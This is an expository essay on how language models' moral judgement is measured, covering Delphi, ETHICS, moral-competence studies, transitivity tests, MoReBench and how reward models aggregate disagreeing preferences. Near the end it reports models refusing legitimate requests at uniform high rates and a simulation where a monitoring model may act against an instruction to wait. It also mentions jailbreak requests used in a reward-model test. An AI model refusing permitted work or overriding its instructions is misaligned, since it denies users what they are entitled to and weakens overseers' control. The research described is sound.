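The Moral Machine and the kidney survey describe each case with a short list of features. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset, which tests language models on moral descriptions in ordinary prose. Its five parts cover justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The common-sense part has scenarios of one or two sentences written by crowdworkers and scenarios of up to six paragraphs from Reddit. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded divisive questions such as capital punishment and mercy killing. The dataset has an ordinary test set and a hard one made up of examples that earlier models tended to get wrong.

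Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report scores on both sets in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the preprint that introduced Delphi. They trained Delphi on 100 further examples from each part, and did the same with T5-11B, the 11-billion-weight Google language model that Delphi is based on.

| Part of ETHICS | What counts as one correct answer | T5-11B, ordinary / hard | Delphi, ordinary / hard |
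|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | All 4 examples in a related group | 33.9% / 21.1% | 55.6% / 43.3% |
| Deontology | All 4 examples in a related group | 16.9% / 11.0% | 49.6% / 31.0% |
| Virtue | All 5 examples in a related group | 1.6% / 0.8% | 29.5% / 18.2% |
| Utilitarianism | The right order for 2 situations | 82.8% / 70.4% | 84.9% / 76.0% |
| Common-sense morality | A single verdict | 69.9% / 55.4% | 81.0% / 69.0% |

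The scores for justice, deontology and virtue are low partly because the marking is strict. The examples in a group differ by small edits, and one mistake fails the whole group. If Delphi's mistakes were independent, a score of 55.6% on groups of four would correspond to about 86% on single examples. The strict marking makes the test more informative, because a model that relies only on words such as "stole" or "promised" will give the same answer to several versions of a case and fail the group.

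Delphi's advantage over T5-11B shows that training on one collection of moral judgements helps with others, although Delphi had already trained on the short common-sense scenarios. Delphi's scores are 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the hard set than on the ordinary one. A model's accuracy on typical cases can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on cases chosen for their difficulty, even when the same researchers labelled both.

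### Delphi's training data

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.67 million judgements, mostly from four existing datasets. Social Chemistry contributes rules of thumb, such as "it is rude to talk loudly in a library", about everyday situations taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. ETHICS contributes its short common-sense scenarios, Moral Stories contributes brief narratives, and Social Bias Frames contributes social media posts marked for offensiveness. A fifth dataset adds a small number of comparisons.

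The 1.67 million entries contain a smaller number of separate moral judgements. About 1.45 million of them derive from Social Chemistry, which contains 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues multiplied these rules by turning statements into questions, attaching the situation to the action, and varying the grammar. They also reversed rules automatically, for example by changing "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" to the false statement "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the label "no, it's ok". Such variations teach a model to give the same verdict under different wordings, but they add no new moral opinions.

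Most of the annotators were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers took the labels from existing datasets and had no direct access to the annotators, so they relied on the demographics reported in the original papers.

Given a description of an action, Delphi outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral claim, it outputs agreement or disagreement, also with a phrase. The researchers started from a model already trained on common-sense questions, because a moral verdict often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, a model can hardly predict what people think of asking a child to touch a socket with a coin unless its training has covered electric shocks. However, a version trained directly from T5-11B, without the common-sense training, scored almost as well.

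### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers agree with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time on examples held out from training. According to the detailed results in the preprint, three crowdworkers judged whether each phrase in a sample of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. Majorities accepted 91.2% of the phrases for actions and 94.3% for moral claims, which average to 92.8%. This is an easier test than predicting what someone would say unprompted, since a rater may accept both "it's rude" and "it's okay" for the same borderline action.

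In an automatic comparison with the stored labels, Delphi matched the label for 80.4% of actions when it had to choose between good, discretionary and bad. Merging "good" and "discretionary" into one class raised this to 93.5%. The researchers merged them because the boundary is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good for people but has little moral merit. The merged task is also easier to guess, as always choosing the most common class would be right 66.1% of the time, compared with 40.6% for three classes.

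The preprint's headline score of 60.2% for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, is for a version that received no examples. That score averages how often GPT-3's answers matched the stored labels, not how human raters judged them. Human raters accepted 82.8% of GPT-3's answers when it first saw 30 examples, so the like-for-like gap is 10 percentage points, not 33. The journal article also reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both now obsolete, and a model without examples also has to guess the Norm Bank's conventions, such as whether a harmless but odd action counts as "discretionary" or "bad".

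A further experiment separated the effect of the moral training data from that of ordinary language training. A smaller version of T5 reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% after training on the full dataset. A thousand times more data roughly halved the error rate. Since 1,400 examples can't cover everyday morality, most of what the model needed must have come from its earlier training on text, where people constantly praise, blame and make excuses. The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on a mixture of simple and elaborate situations gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for seven times as many simple situations.

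### Changing the details of a case

To test whether Delphi could follow changes of context, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple actions. Delphi called ignoring a phone call from a friend "rude", but changed its answer to "it's ok" when the caller was a friend "with whom I just had a fight". Mowing the lawn late at night is also rude, though not for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. Delphi judged 88.7% of these situations correctly. GPT-3 judged 75.4% correctly when given three examples and 72.6% when given thirty, and tended to keep its original judgement however the details changed.

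The added details always moved Delphi's answer in the same direction as people's judgements, and 74.5% of the time by a similar amount. This is strong evidence that Delphi does more than match the verb in a sentence to a stored verdict. But the researchers wrote the situations themselves, in the short format of the training data.

Questions from the public were harder. Delphi's online demonstration attracted more than four million queries, many from people trying to elicit mistakes. On 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from users and crowdworkers, human raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers and 75.8% of GPT-3's. Delphi's lead of 4.8 percentage points was about half its lead on the Norm Bank. The test may also favour Delphi, because its own answers became the reference labels whenever crowdworkers had approved them.

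The model made some mistakes that people would hardly ever make. It labelled "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. It labelled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but doing so "if others don't see it" okay. It rated practising the drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and running a blender equally rude at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can wrongly reverse the verdict on a bad one. A model can have a low average loss and still make such errors, since hardly any training examples mention genocide and employment together.

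### Culture, law and bias

Delphi's knowledge of customs outside the United States is patchy. Its answer for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek was "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which the researchers consider correct, but "okay" in Qatar. Its answer for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka was "it's normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. In these cases the model seems to default to the verdict an American would give if no country were mentioned.

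Delphi's answers about the law were sometimes contradictory. For stealing money out of boredom, and for running a red light in a hurry, it gave the class "bad" but the phrase "it's okay". The researchers also counted it as a mistake that Delphi's answer for running a red light in an emergency was "okay", because they thought a machine should not endorse illegal acts. But many people would agree with that answer, so it may well be right if the aim is to predict people's judgements. The researchers' objection is about what machines ought to say.

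In a larger test, the researchers checked Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights and treated any disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.1% for identities connected with wealth and class, such as homeless people, about 3% for continent of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

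When the researchers replaced "have the right" with "should have the right", the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have described how the world is rather than how it should be. "People from North Korea have the right to liberty" is false as a description of North Korean law but true as a claim about justice, and the original wording could mean either. The disagreements that remained under the second wording, several of them about homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to explain this way.

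### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies, which they present as steps towards Rawls's idea of adjusting judgements and principles to each other. For the first, they took about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Delphi+, a new model also trained on the corrected answers, disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%, and was equally accurate on the Norm Bank. The choice of queries reflected the researchers' concern for justice, but the labels still came from crowdworkers.

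The second remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it first collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, which include a negative verdict on "mass genocide" and a positive one on "achieve a greater good". It then adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Some of these verdicts conflict. To decide which to keep, the program maximises

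Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it discards it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum runs over conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program discards at least one verdict of the pair. Keeping a verdict adds its weight to the total, and discarding it adds one point for each conflict with a verdict that stays. Delphi's verdict on the original phrase has a weight of 3, so the program discards it only when it conflicts with at least three others, and must discard it when it conflicts with more than three. Verdicts from rules and from parts of the phrase have a weight of 1. The answer is the majority of the remaining verdicts, which is negative for genocide.

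Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions on which Delphi had done poorly, and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage is that a person can see which verdicts and rules produced an answer and change them. The rules are not guaranteed to be right, and the researchers say they chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, not to endorse them. The rules also still depend on a learned model to detect from the wording whether an action involves killing or deceit.

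### An audit with psychological questionnaires

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) examined whether Delphi's answers follow any recognisable moral outlook, which percentages of agreement do not show. They gave the online version three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They rewrote the items to suit a system that answers only "good", "bad" or "discretionary", and worded many of them in several ways.

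One questionnaire measures how much weight people give to autonomy (individual rights and freedom), community (duty and interdependence) and divinity (purity and religious tradition). Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community. On a second questionnaire, based on Jonathan Haidt's theory of five moral foundations, care and fairness scored higher than authority, purity and loyalty. The third measures support for two parts of utilitarianism. Delphi's answers always supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important, and never supported harming one person for the greater good.

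Surveys have found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated Americans, who are also overrepresented among crowdworkers. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the people who labelled its data, and they suspect that taking the majority label removed whatever diversity those people had. On abortion, for example, an early version of Delphi answered "it's murder" and a later one "it's acceptable". Neither answer reflects the division among Americans, 39% of whom thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, according to a 2021 poll.

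The questionnaires did not predict Delphi's answers to particular stories very well. Delphi consistently rejected harm for the greater good in the questionnaires, but it approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one. It opposed pushing a man off a bridge to save the five, and the sacrifice in all eight other dilemmas. Fraser and colleagues also expected a system that emphasised autonomy to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned the acts in all five stories of this kind.

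Delphi also classed 11 of 16 merely unconventional acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People who rated the same acts saw almost nothing immoral in them. The training data probably explain much of this difference, because the Norm Bank deliberately mixes morality with manners and practical advice. Its "bad" class covers what is rude, disgusting or dangerous as well as what is wrong, so a model that learns the labels well will also confuse these categories.

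The link to the annotators' demographics is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with group averages from other studies because nobody had given the annotators the questionnaires. Delphi was also sensitive to wording. It rejected both the claim that following a society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong. In early trials of Haidt's questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every concrete statement, so the researchers had to measure how firmly it rejected mild denials such as "sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". A system's score on that part of the questionnaire may therefore reflect how it handles words like "sometimes" as well as what it has learned about loyalty.

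### General-purpose language models

Later language models can come close to average moral opinion without training on a special moral dataset. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. A correlation near 1 means that the two sets of ratings put the scenarios in almost the same order. A high correlation is easier to achieve when the scenarios range from kindness to murder than when they are all borderline, and the average doesn't show how much individual raters disagreed.

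A model's answers can match one population's moral judgements better than another's. Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey, which includes many moral questions, with those of people in dozens of countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. Delphi showed the same weakness over table manners in India, although the GPT model was trained on far more text from around the world.

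Prediction also gets worse on dilemmas. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of Americans. The models had a stronger preference for inaction over action than the people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Newer models have replaced all of these and may score differently. Testing them the same way would require new scenarios, because the old ones and the public's answers are now in the text that models learn from.

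### Agreement with whom, and about what

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Suppose a test contains 950 everyday situations on which nearly everyone agrees and 50 on which people's reasons conflict. A model that gets 96% of the first group and 40% of the second right scores 93.2% overall. Datasets of everyday conduct contain many uncontroversial situations, such as helping a friend. The ETHICS dataset excludes divisive questions by design, which makes its labels more reliable but the test less demanding.

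The score also reflects the judgements of a particular group of labellers. Delphi's 92.8% is the share of its answers that at least two of three crowdworkers accepted. Each answer was about a short English description whose writer had already chosen which facts to mention, whereas a nurse or a judge usually has to find those facts first. The results give good reason to expect Delphi to predict what similar crowdworkers would say about similar descriptions, but much less reason to rely on it for other people's judgements or for situations that nobody has yet described.

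## Does a model that predicts moral judgements also respond to moral reasons?

Saying that a model "encodes" an ethical judgement can mean three things. Its outputs may match people's verdicts, which is what Delphi's 92.8% measures. It may have an internal representation of something like cruelty that drives its outputs, and researchers can look for this in its activations. Or its verdicts may depend on the considerations that justify them, so that they change when a morally important fact changes and stay the same when an unimportant one does.

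A model can predict moral judgements without responding to moral reasons. If every justified broken promise in a training set happens to involve a hospital, a model might learn to excuse any broken promise whose description mentions one. Its outputs would match the labels, and researchers might even find the internal feature for "hospital" that produces them. But the model would also excuse someone who promised to visit a friend in hospital and went shopping instead. Conversely, a model that responded to moral reasons would disagree with labellers who shared a prejudice.

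### Performance and competence

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Fairness is not his reason, so he might cheat a customer if that were more profitable. In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper draws a similar distinction for AI between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

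According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the team thinks that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. No test can cover every patient a model might assess for an organ transplant. If the model responds to the considerations that matter, there is some reason to expect it to decide well about patients unlike those in the test. May notes that many people in recent studies preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, and even to that of the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*, but he objects that plausible advice does not establish moral expertise.

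Haas and her co-authors describe three difficulties in testing for competence, one of which they call the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) write in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a model may "imitate the surface form of moral reasoning" without stable commitments underneath. Because a model may recall answers to the standard dilemmas, Haas and her co-authors recommend unfamiliar questions that a model would get wrong by guessing the expected answer, such as one about artificial insemination that produces a bizarre family tree.

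Another difficulty is that many considerations can bear on a case, and their relevance depends on the context, as particularists stress. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant ones change the answer. The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism. A single answer key is not enough because standards differ between cultures and professions, and the team suggests that a global initiative may have to develop tests for particular cultures.

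### What most tests measure

Few published tests can distinguish competence from performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one collect verdicts from the models, and 52 compare the answers with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels. Only 33 collect justifications, and 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. None tests whether the justification a model gives is the basis of its verdict, so a model would pass if it gave a good argument for a verdict it had reached on some other basis.

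Nearly all the papers also use short descriptions like Delphi's, in which the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They call the ability to pick out those facts moral sensitivity. For example, an assistant that handles a care home's email should notice, without being asked to look for moral problems, that a resident's complaint of hunger matters more than the new parking rota. The survey found that 23 papers test moral sensitivity, though often only indirectly. Three test whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

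Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that most hard moral questions have a reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would instead ask whether a model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. This avoids marking a model down for siding with a reasonable minority, although someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends.

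### Finding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested moral sensitivity directly. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received twelve short cases from published research. For each case, the models had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information needed. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about a few cases each. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from a model.

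The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons and fixed the score of the human answers at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means the assessors would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public on this task, and none did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

For a second experiment, the researchers adapted twelve cases from an unpublished collection, which the models could not have seen in training. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and they surrounded the important facts with irrelevant detail. This time no model beat the public at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model did significantly worse, and the other three did about as well. Claude scored −0.35, so assessors would prefer its list to the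 public's about 41% of the time. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons for the features or drawing a conclusion from them.

Buried detail is a plausible cause of the reversal, but the cases were also new and more neutrally worded, and the human answers came from a different group of 22 people. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case in both experiments, so stronger human answers in the second would also have lowered the models' scores. It is also uncertain how well the assessors' preferences measure moral insight. The second experiment included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any task. Either their training does not help with such cases, or the assessors did not notice where it did.

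Members of the same team ran a larger study without human assessors. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (July 2026) reasoned that a morally sensitive model should list the same relevant features of a case before and after irrelevant material is added. They had GPT-5.4 write more than 4,500 cases and kept 1,000, which cover the five kinds of moral concern in Haidt's theory in four settings, ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They added an unrelated short story, irrelevant detail within the case or an unrelated chat. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the relevant features of each version.

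To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns a phrase into a vector of 4,096 numbers, with phrases of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 if the vectors point the same way. They matched each feature in one list to the closest feature in the other, then averaged the similarities. The models' mean scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect a failure.

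The study is good evidence that current models keep track of the general subject of a case when irrelevant text is added, but weaker evidence that they keep every important fact. Suppose a model lists eight features of a case, then omits one of them, that the patient never consented, when irrelevant text is added. If the other seven features each have a match of 0.88 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, the average falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could score perfectly by producing the same generic list for every version.

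The choice of cases probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier experiment, whose twelve new cases avoided morally loaded words. The larger July study selected cases using a dictionary of moral vocabulary and favoured those that scored highest. Relevant facts are easier to find if the text calls them "betrayal" or "cruelty". The July study's models were also newer and ran at high reasoning effort. Each had to match its own answer to the clean case, whereas the earlier experiment compared the model's answers with a person's.

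### Scoring the reasoning

A longer answer gives researchers more to assess than a list of features. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning about a dilemma, regardless of its conclusion. In some of the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas, the model has to give advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others it has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers.

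Each criterion covers one aspect of an answer, such as mentioning a particular consideration or explaining how two considerations interact. It has a weight between +3, for a critically important point, and −3, for a critically harmful one. A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse. Another language model decides which criteria a response meets.

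The researchers checked whether the criteria favour particular conclusions. Two groups of experts wrote analyses of about 500 words arguing for opposite courses of action in 30 dilemmas. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This supports the claim that the benchmark can reward good reasoning on either side of a question.

Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best models score about 60% to 70%, and Chiu and her colleagues conclude that moral reasoning in leading models is lacking. They also found that success on mathematics, coding and science tests does not predict success on theirs. Yet the experts' analyses scored lower than the best models. The comparison is rough, because the experts wrote about only 30 dilemmas and had a target length. Still, a score of 65% cannot by itself show that a model reasons worse than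 a philosopher. It may mean that no single answer covers 20 or more criteria.

Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. The models' scores rose as high as 89%. Some expert criteria were ambiguous, and once the researchers tightened those criteria, the models' scores on the original task also improved significantly. Lazar concludes that the problem of reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

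The result shows that models can identify the considerations an expert would raise, at least in a written case. It does less to answer the facsimile problem, since a model trained on a lot of moral philosophy could predict these considerations without using them in its decisions. A more direct test would be to remove from the case a consideration the model had labelled critically important, and check whether its decision changed accordingly.

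### Choices that fit together

If a model weighs moral considerations against one another, its choices should also form a pattern. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for a minimal one, called transitivity. A model that treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C should treat A as worse than C. If it doesn't, no ranking by wrongness can reproduce its choices.

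The researchers used seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They showed each model two one-sentence violations of different principles and asked which was worse. Seven principles give 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, each of the five models produced 12 sets of 21 choices, or 60 sets in all. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

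Write P(x, y) for the probability that a model calls x worse than y. Under the weakest standard, a single ranking must predict the more probable answer for every pair, and 60% of the sets met it. A stricter version requires a probability of at least 90% in the direction of the ranking, which only 13% achieved. A further standard allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so the probabilities must satisfy

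P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

If x is always chosen over y, and y over z, but x is chosen over z only half the time, a single ranking meets the weakest standard, but no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. Only 22% of the sets fitted a mixture. The mixture standard is relevant to pluralism because Haas et al. argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments.

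The 60% figure is far above chance. Of the 2,097,152 ways to settle 21 pairs, only 5,040 correspond to a ranking, so a model that chose at random would pass about once in 400 sets. The models' choices therefore have a good deal of structure, but much of it seems to have little to do with morality. Reversing the order of the two sentences changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but as the second least bad when the sentences were reversed.

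Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, as most people had in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking matched none of the individual sets. A model's average answers can therefore resemble people's even when its separate choices follow no stable ranking.

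Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. Lazar reports a different test of consistency, carried out with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each step offering more of something that makes the statement worth choosing. The models put the steps in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when the models had to choose between each step and the same outside statement, they did not always choose the higher steps more often. The best scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10%.

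### From analysis to action

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can have either without the other, and he thinks a doctorate in moral philosophy is not the most direct way to learn to behave better. Lists of features and written analyses measure analytical competence.

Libert and colleagues looked at actions instead. In one of their three simulations, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers raised the harm in five steps, from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They accepted either choice, but a model that intervenes over a small leak, waits over a larger one and intervenes again over one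 larger still is not responding consistently to the harm. In other versions, they added a fact that settled whether the model should intervene, such as a manager's permission to act.

None of the nine models tested behaved coherently across all three simulations, and success in one did not predict success in another. Paraphrasing a situation could also change what a model did. These results count against reliable practical competence, although three simulations are a narrow basis for judging any model.

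Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around rules. Some of the rules were legitimate, and others were absurd, unjust or imposed without authority. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while Grok helped with many of the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the cases. Lazar attributes the failures to the way developers train models to behave, not to a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may identify a reason correctly in an essay but fail to act on it when making a decision.

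This difference between tasks accounts for much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Models tend to look best when they have time to reason and the task is to name relevant considerations. They look worse when their choices have to be consistent with one another or when they have to act. Newer models may be better at all of these tasks, but the models' age alone can't explain the contrast, because the transitivity test and the simulations also used recent systems.

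### Does competence need agency or feeling?

Some philosophers would deny that any test of behaviour can establish moral competence. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on feeling. The sentimentalist David Hume argued that someone who examines every fact about a murder will not find its wrongness until they turn to their own feeling of disapproval. On this view, a system without feelings could list everything that makes an act cruel and still not judge it to be wrong.

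Another argument, based on agency, is that to act for a moral reason, someone must be committed to something and able to answer for the choice. A language model can produce an argument for either side of a dilemma on request, which suggests that it is committed to neither. Snoswell and colleagues themselves say that language models are not "integrated individuals" and find it unsurprising that their moral understanding does not predict their behaviour. In a related criticism, *Limitations of Computational Morality* describes the attempt to put ethics into algorithmic terms as misguided because it lacks a clear understanding of ethics in practice, and calls for an account of moral competence before anyone decides whether AI can improve people morally.

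The usual reply is that reliable sensitivity to reasons is enough. A hospital considering a model to help allocate organs needs to know whether it will respond to medical need and ignore the patient's surname. An exhausted nurse who feels nothing at the end of a night shift can still put the sickest patient first, and few people would call her incompetent. The definition Haas and her co-authors use mentions considerations and outputs but not feelings. The reply also doesn't require anyone to blame a machine. When Snoswell and colleagues say what a model ought to do, they mean that a failure could justify guilt or blame on the part of its user or developer.

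The reply does not refute sentimentalism, because a sentimentalist can accept that the model is useful and still deny that it makes moral judgements. Feelings may also have practical effects that a test of reliability should take into account. Sympathy makes people notice a stranger's distress without being asked to look for it, and guilt can make them keep to a decision that has become inconvenient. A system without feelings would need another way to produce these effects. Lazar leaves the question open, suggesting that a morally competent system without feelings might be a counterexample to sentimentalism, but that the theory might gain support if a model's moral judgements depend on internal mechanisms that function like emotions.

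On the practical standard, a system without feelings could be competent. May does not believe current systems are competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He separates this from the question of when, if ever, an AI system would have moral status or rights.

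## Do people's recorded choices determine a set of values to learn?

A model can learn people's values from their choices only if the choices fit one set of values better than others. Several things can prevent this. People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on different days. The model may make wrong assumptions about how people decide. Even perfectly consistent choices are compatible with opposite values. These problems affect even a developer who only wants to know what people value, not whether those values are right.

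### Disagreement and the Borda count

A reward model gives each option a single score, so training has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The voting system for self-driving cars did this explicitly, by averaging voters' weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary training on comparisons combines preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

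Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Option | Share preferring it to each rival | Total | Average | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A would beat either rival in a two-way vote, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true share is 60%. More data will not correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the shares in the table.

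The proof uses the fact that when a Bradley-Terry model's loss is as low as possible, each option's predicted probabilities of beating its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The result assumes that the data is unlimited, that the model can give any option any score, and that every pair comes up equally often. If the data compared only A and B, for example, A would score higher.

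People can therefore change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would come first with 1.2.

B could reasonably win, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Whether it is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons do not record. If everyone could rate the options on a common scale from 0 to 10, the larger group might rate A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the smaller group might rate B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B would then have the higher average, 9.4 against 6. But if the larger group rated B at only 1 and the smaller group rated A at 8, with the other ratings unchanged, A would have the higher average, 9.2 against 4.6. People would answer every comparison the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method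 can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 50 units each because they learn how to pay for college. Users gain 9.2 units on average from the information, but 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

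Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would recover the average if everyone used the scale the same way, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme views. Comparisons produce the right order under some conditions, such as when the differences between people act like random noise of the same size and shape for every option.

Labellers' choices can also disagree because their instructions differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which reply is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. The reward model's input does not indicate which question the labeller was answering. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52.4% of these requests,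 compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each reply, and ranked replies by a score near the bottom of the range, which reduced the rate to 13.4%. The model picked the more helpful reply to ordinary requests 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Ranking by the bottom of the range gives objections more weight than approval. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but it is another choice about how to combine people's preferences that the data don't determine.

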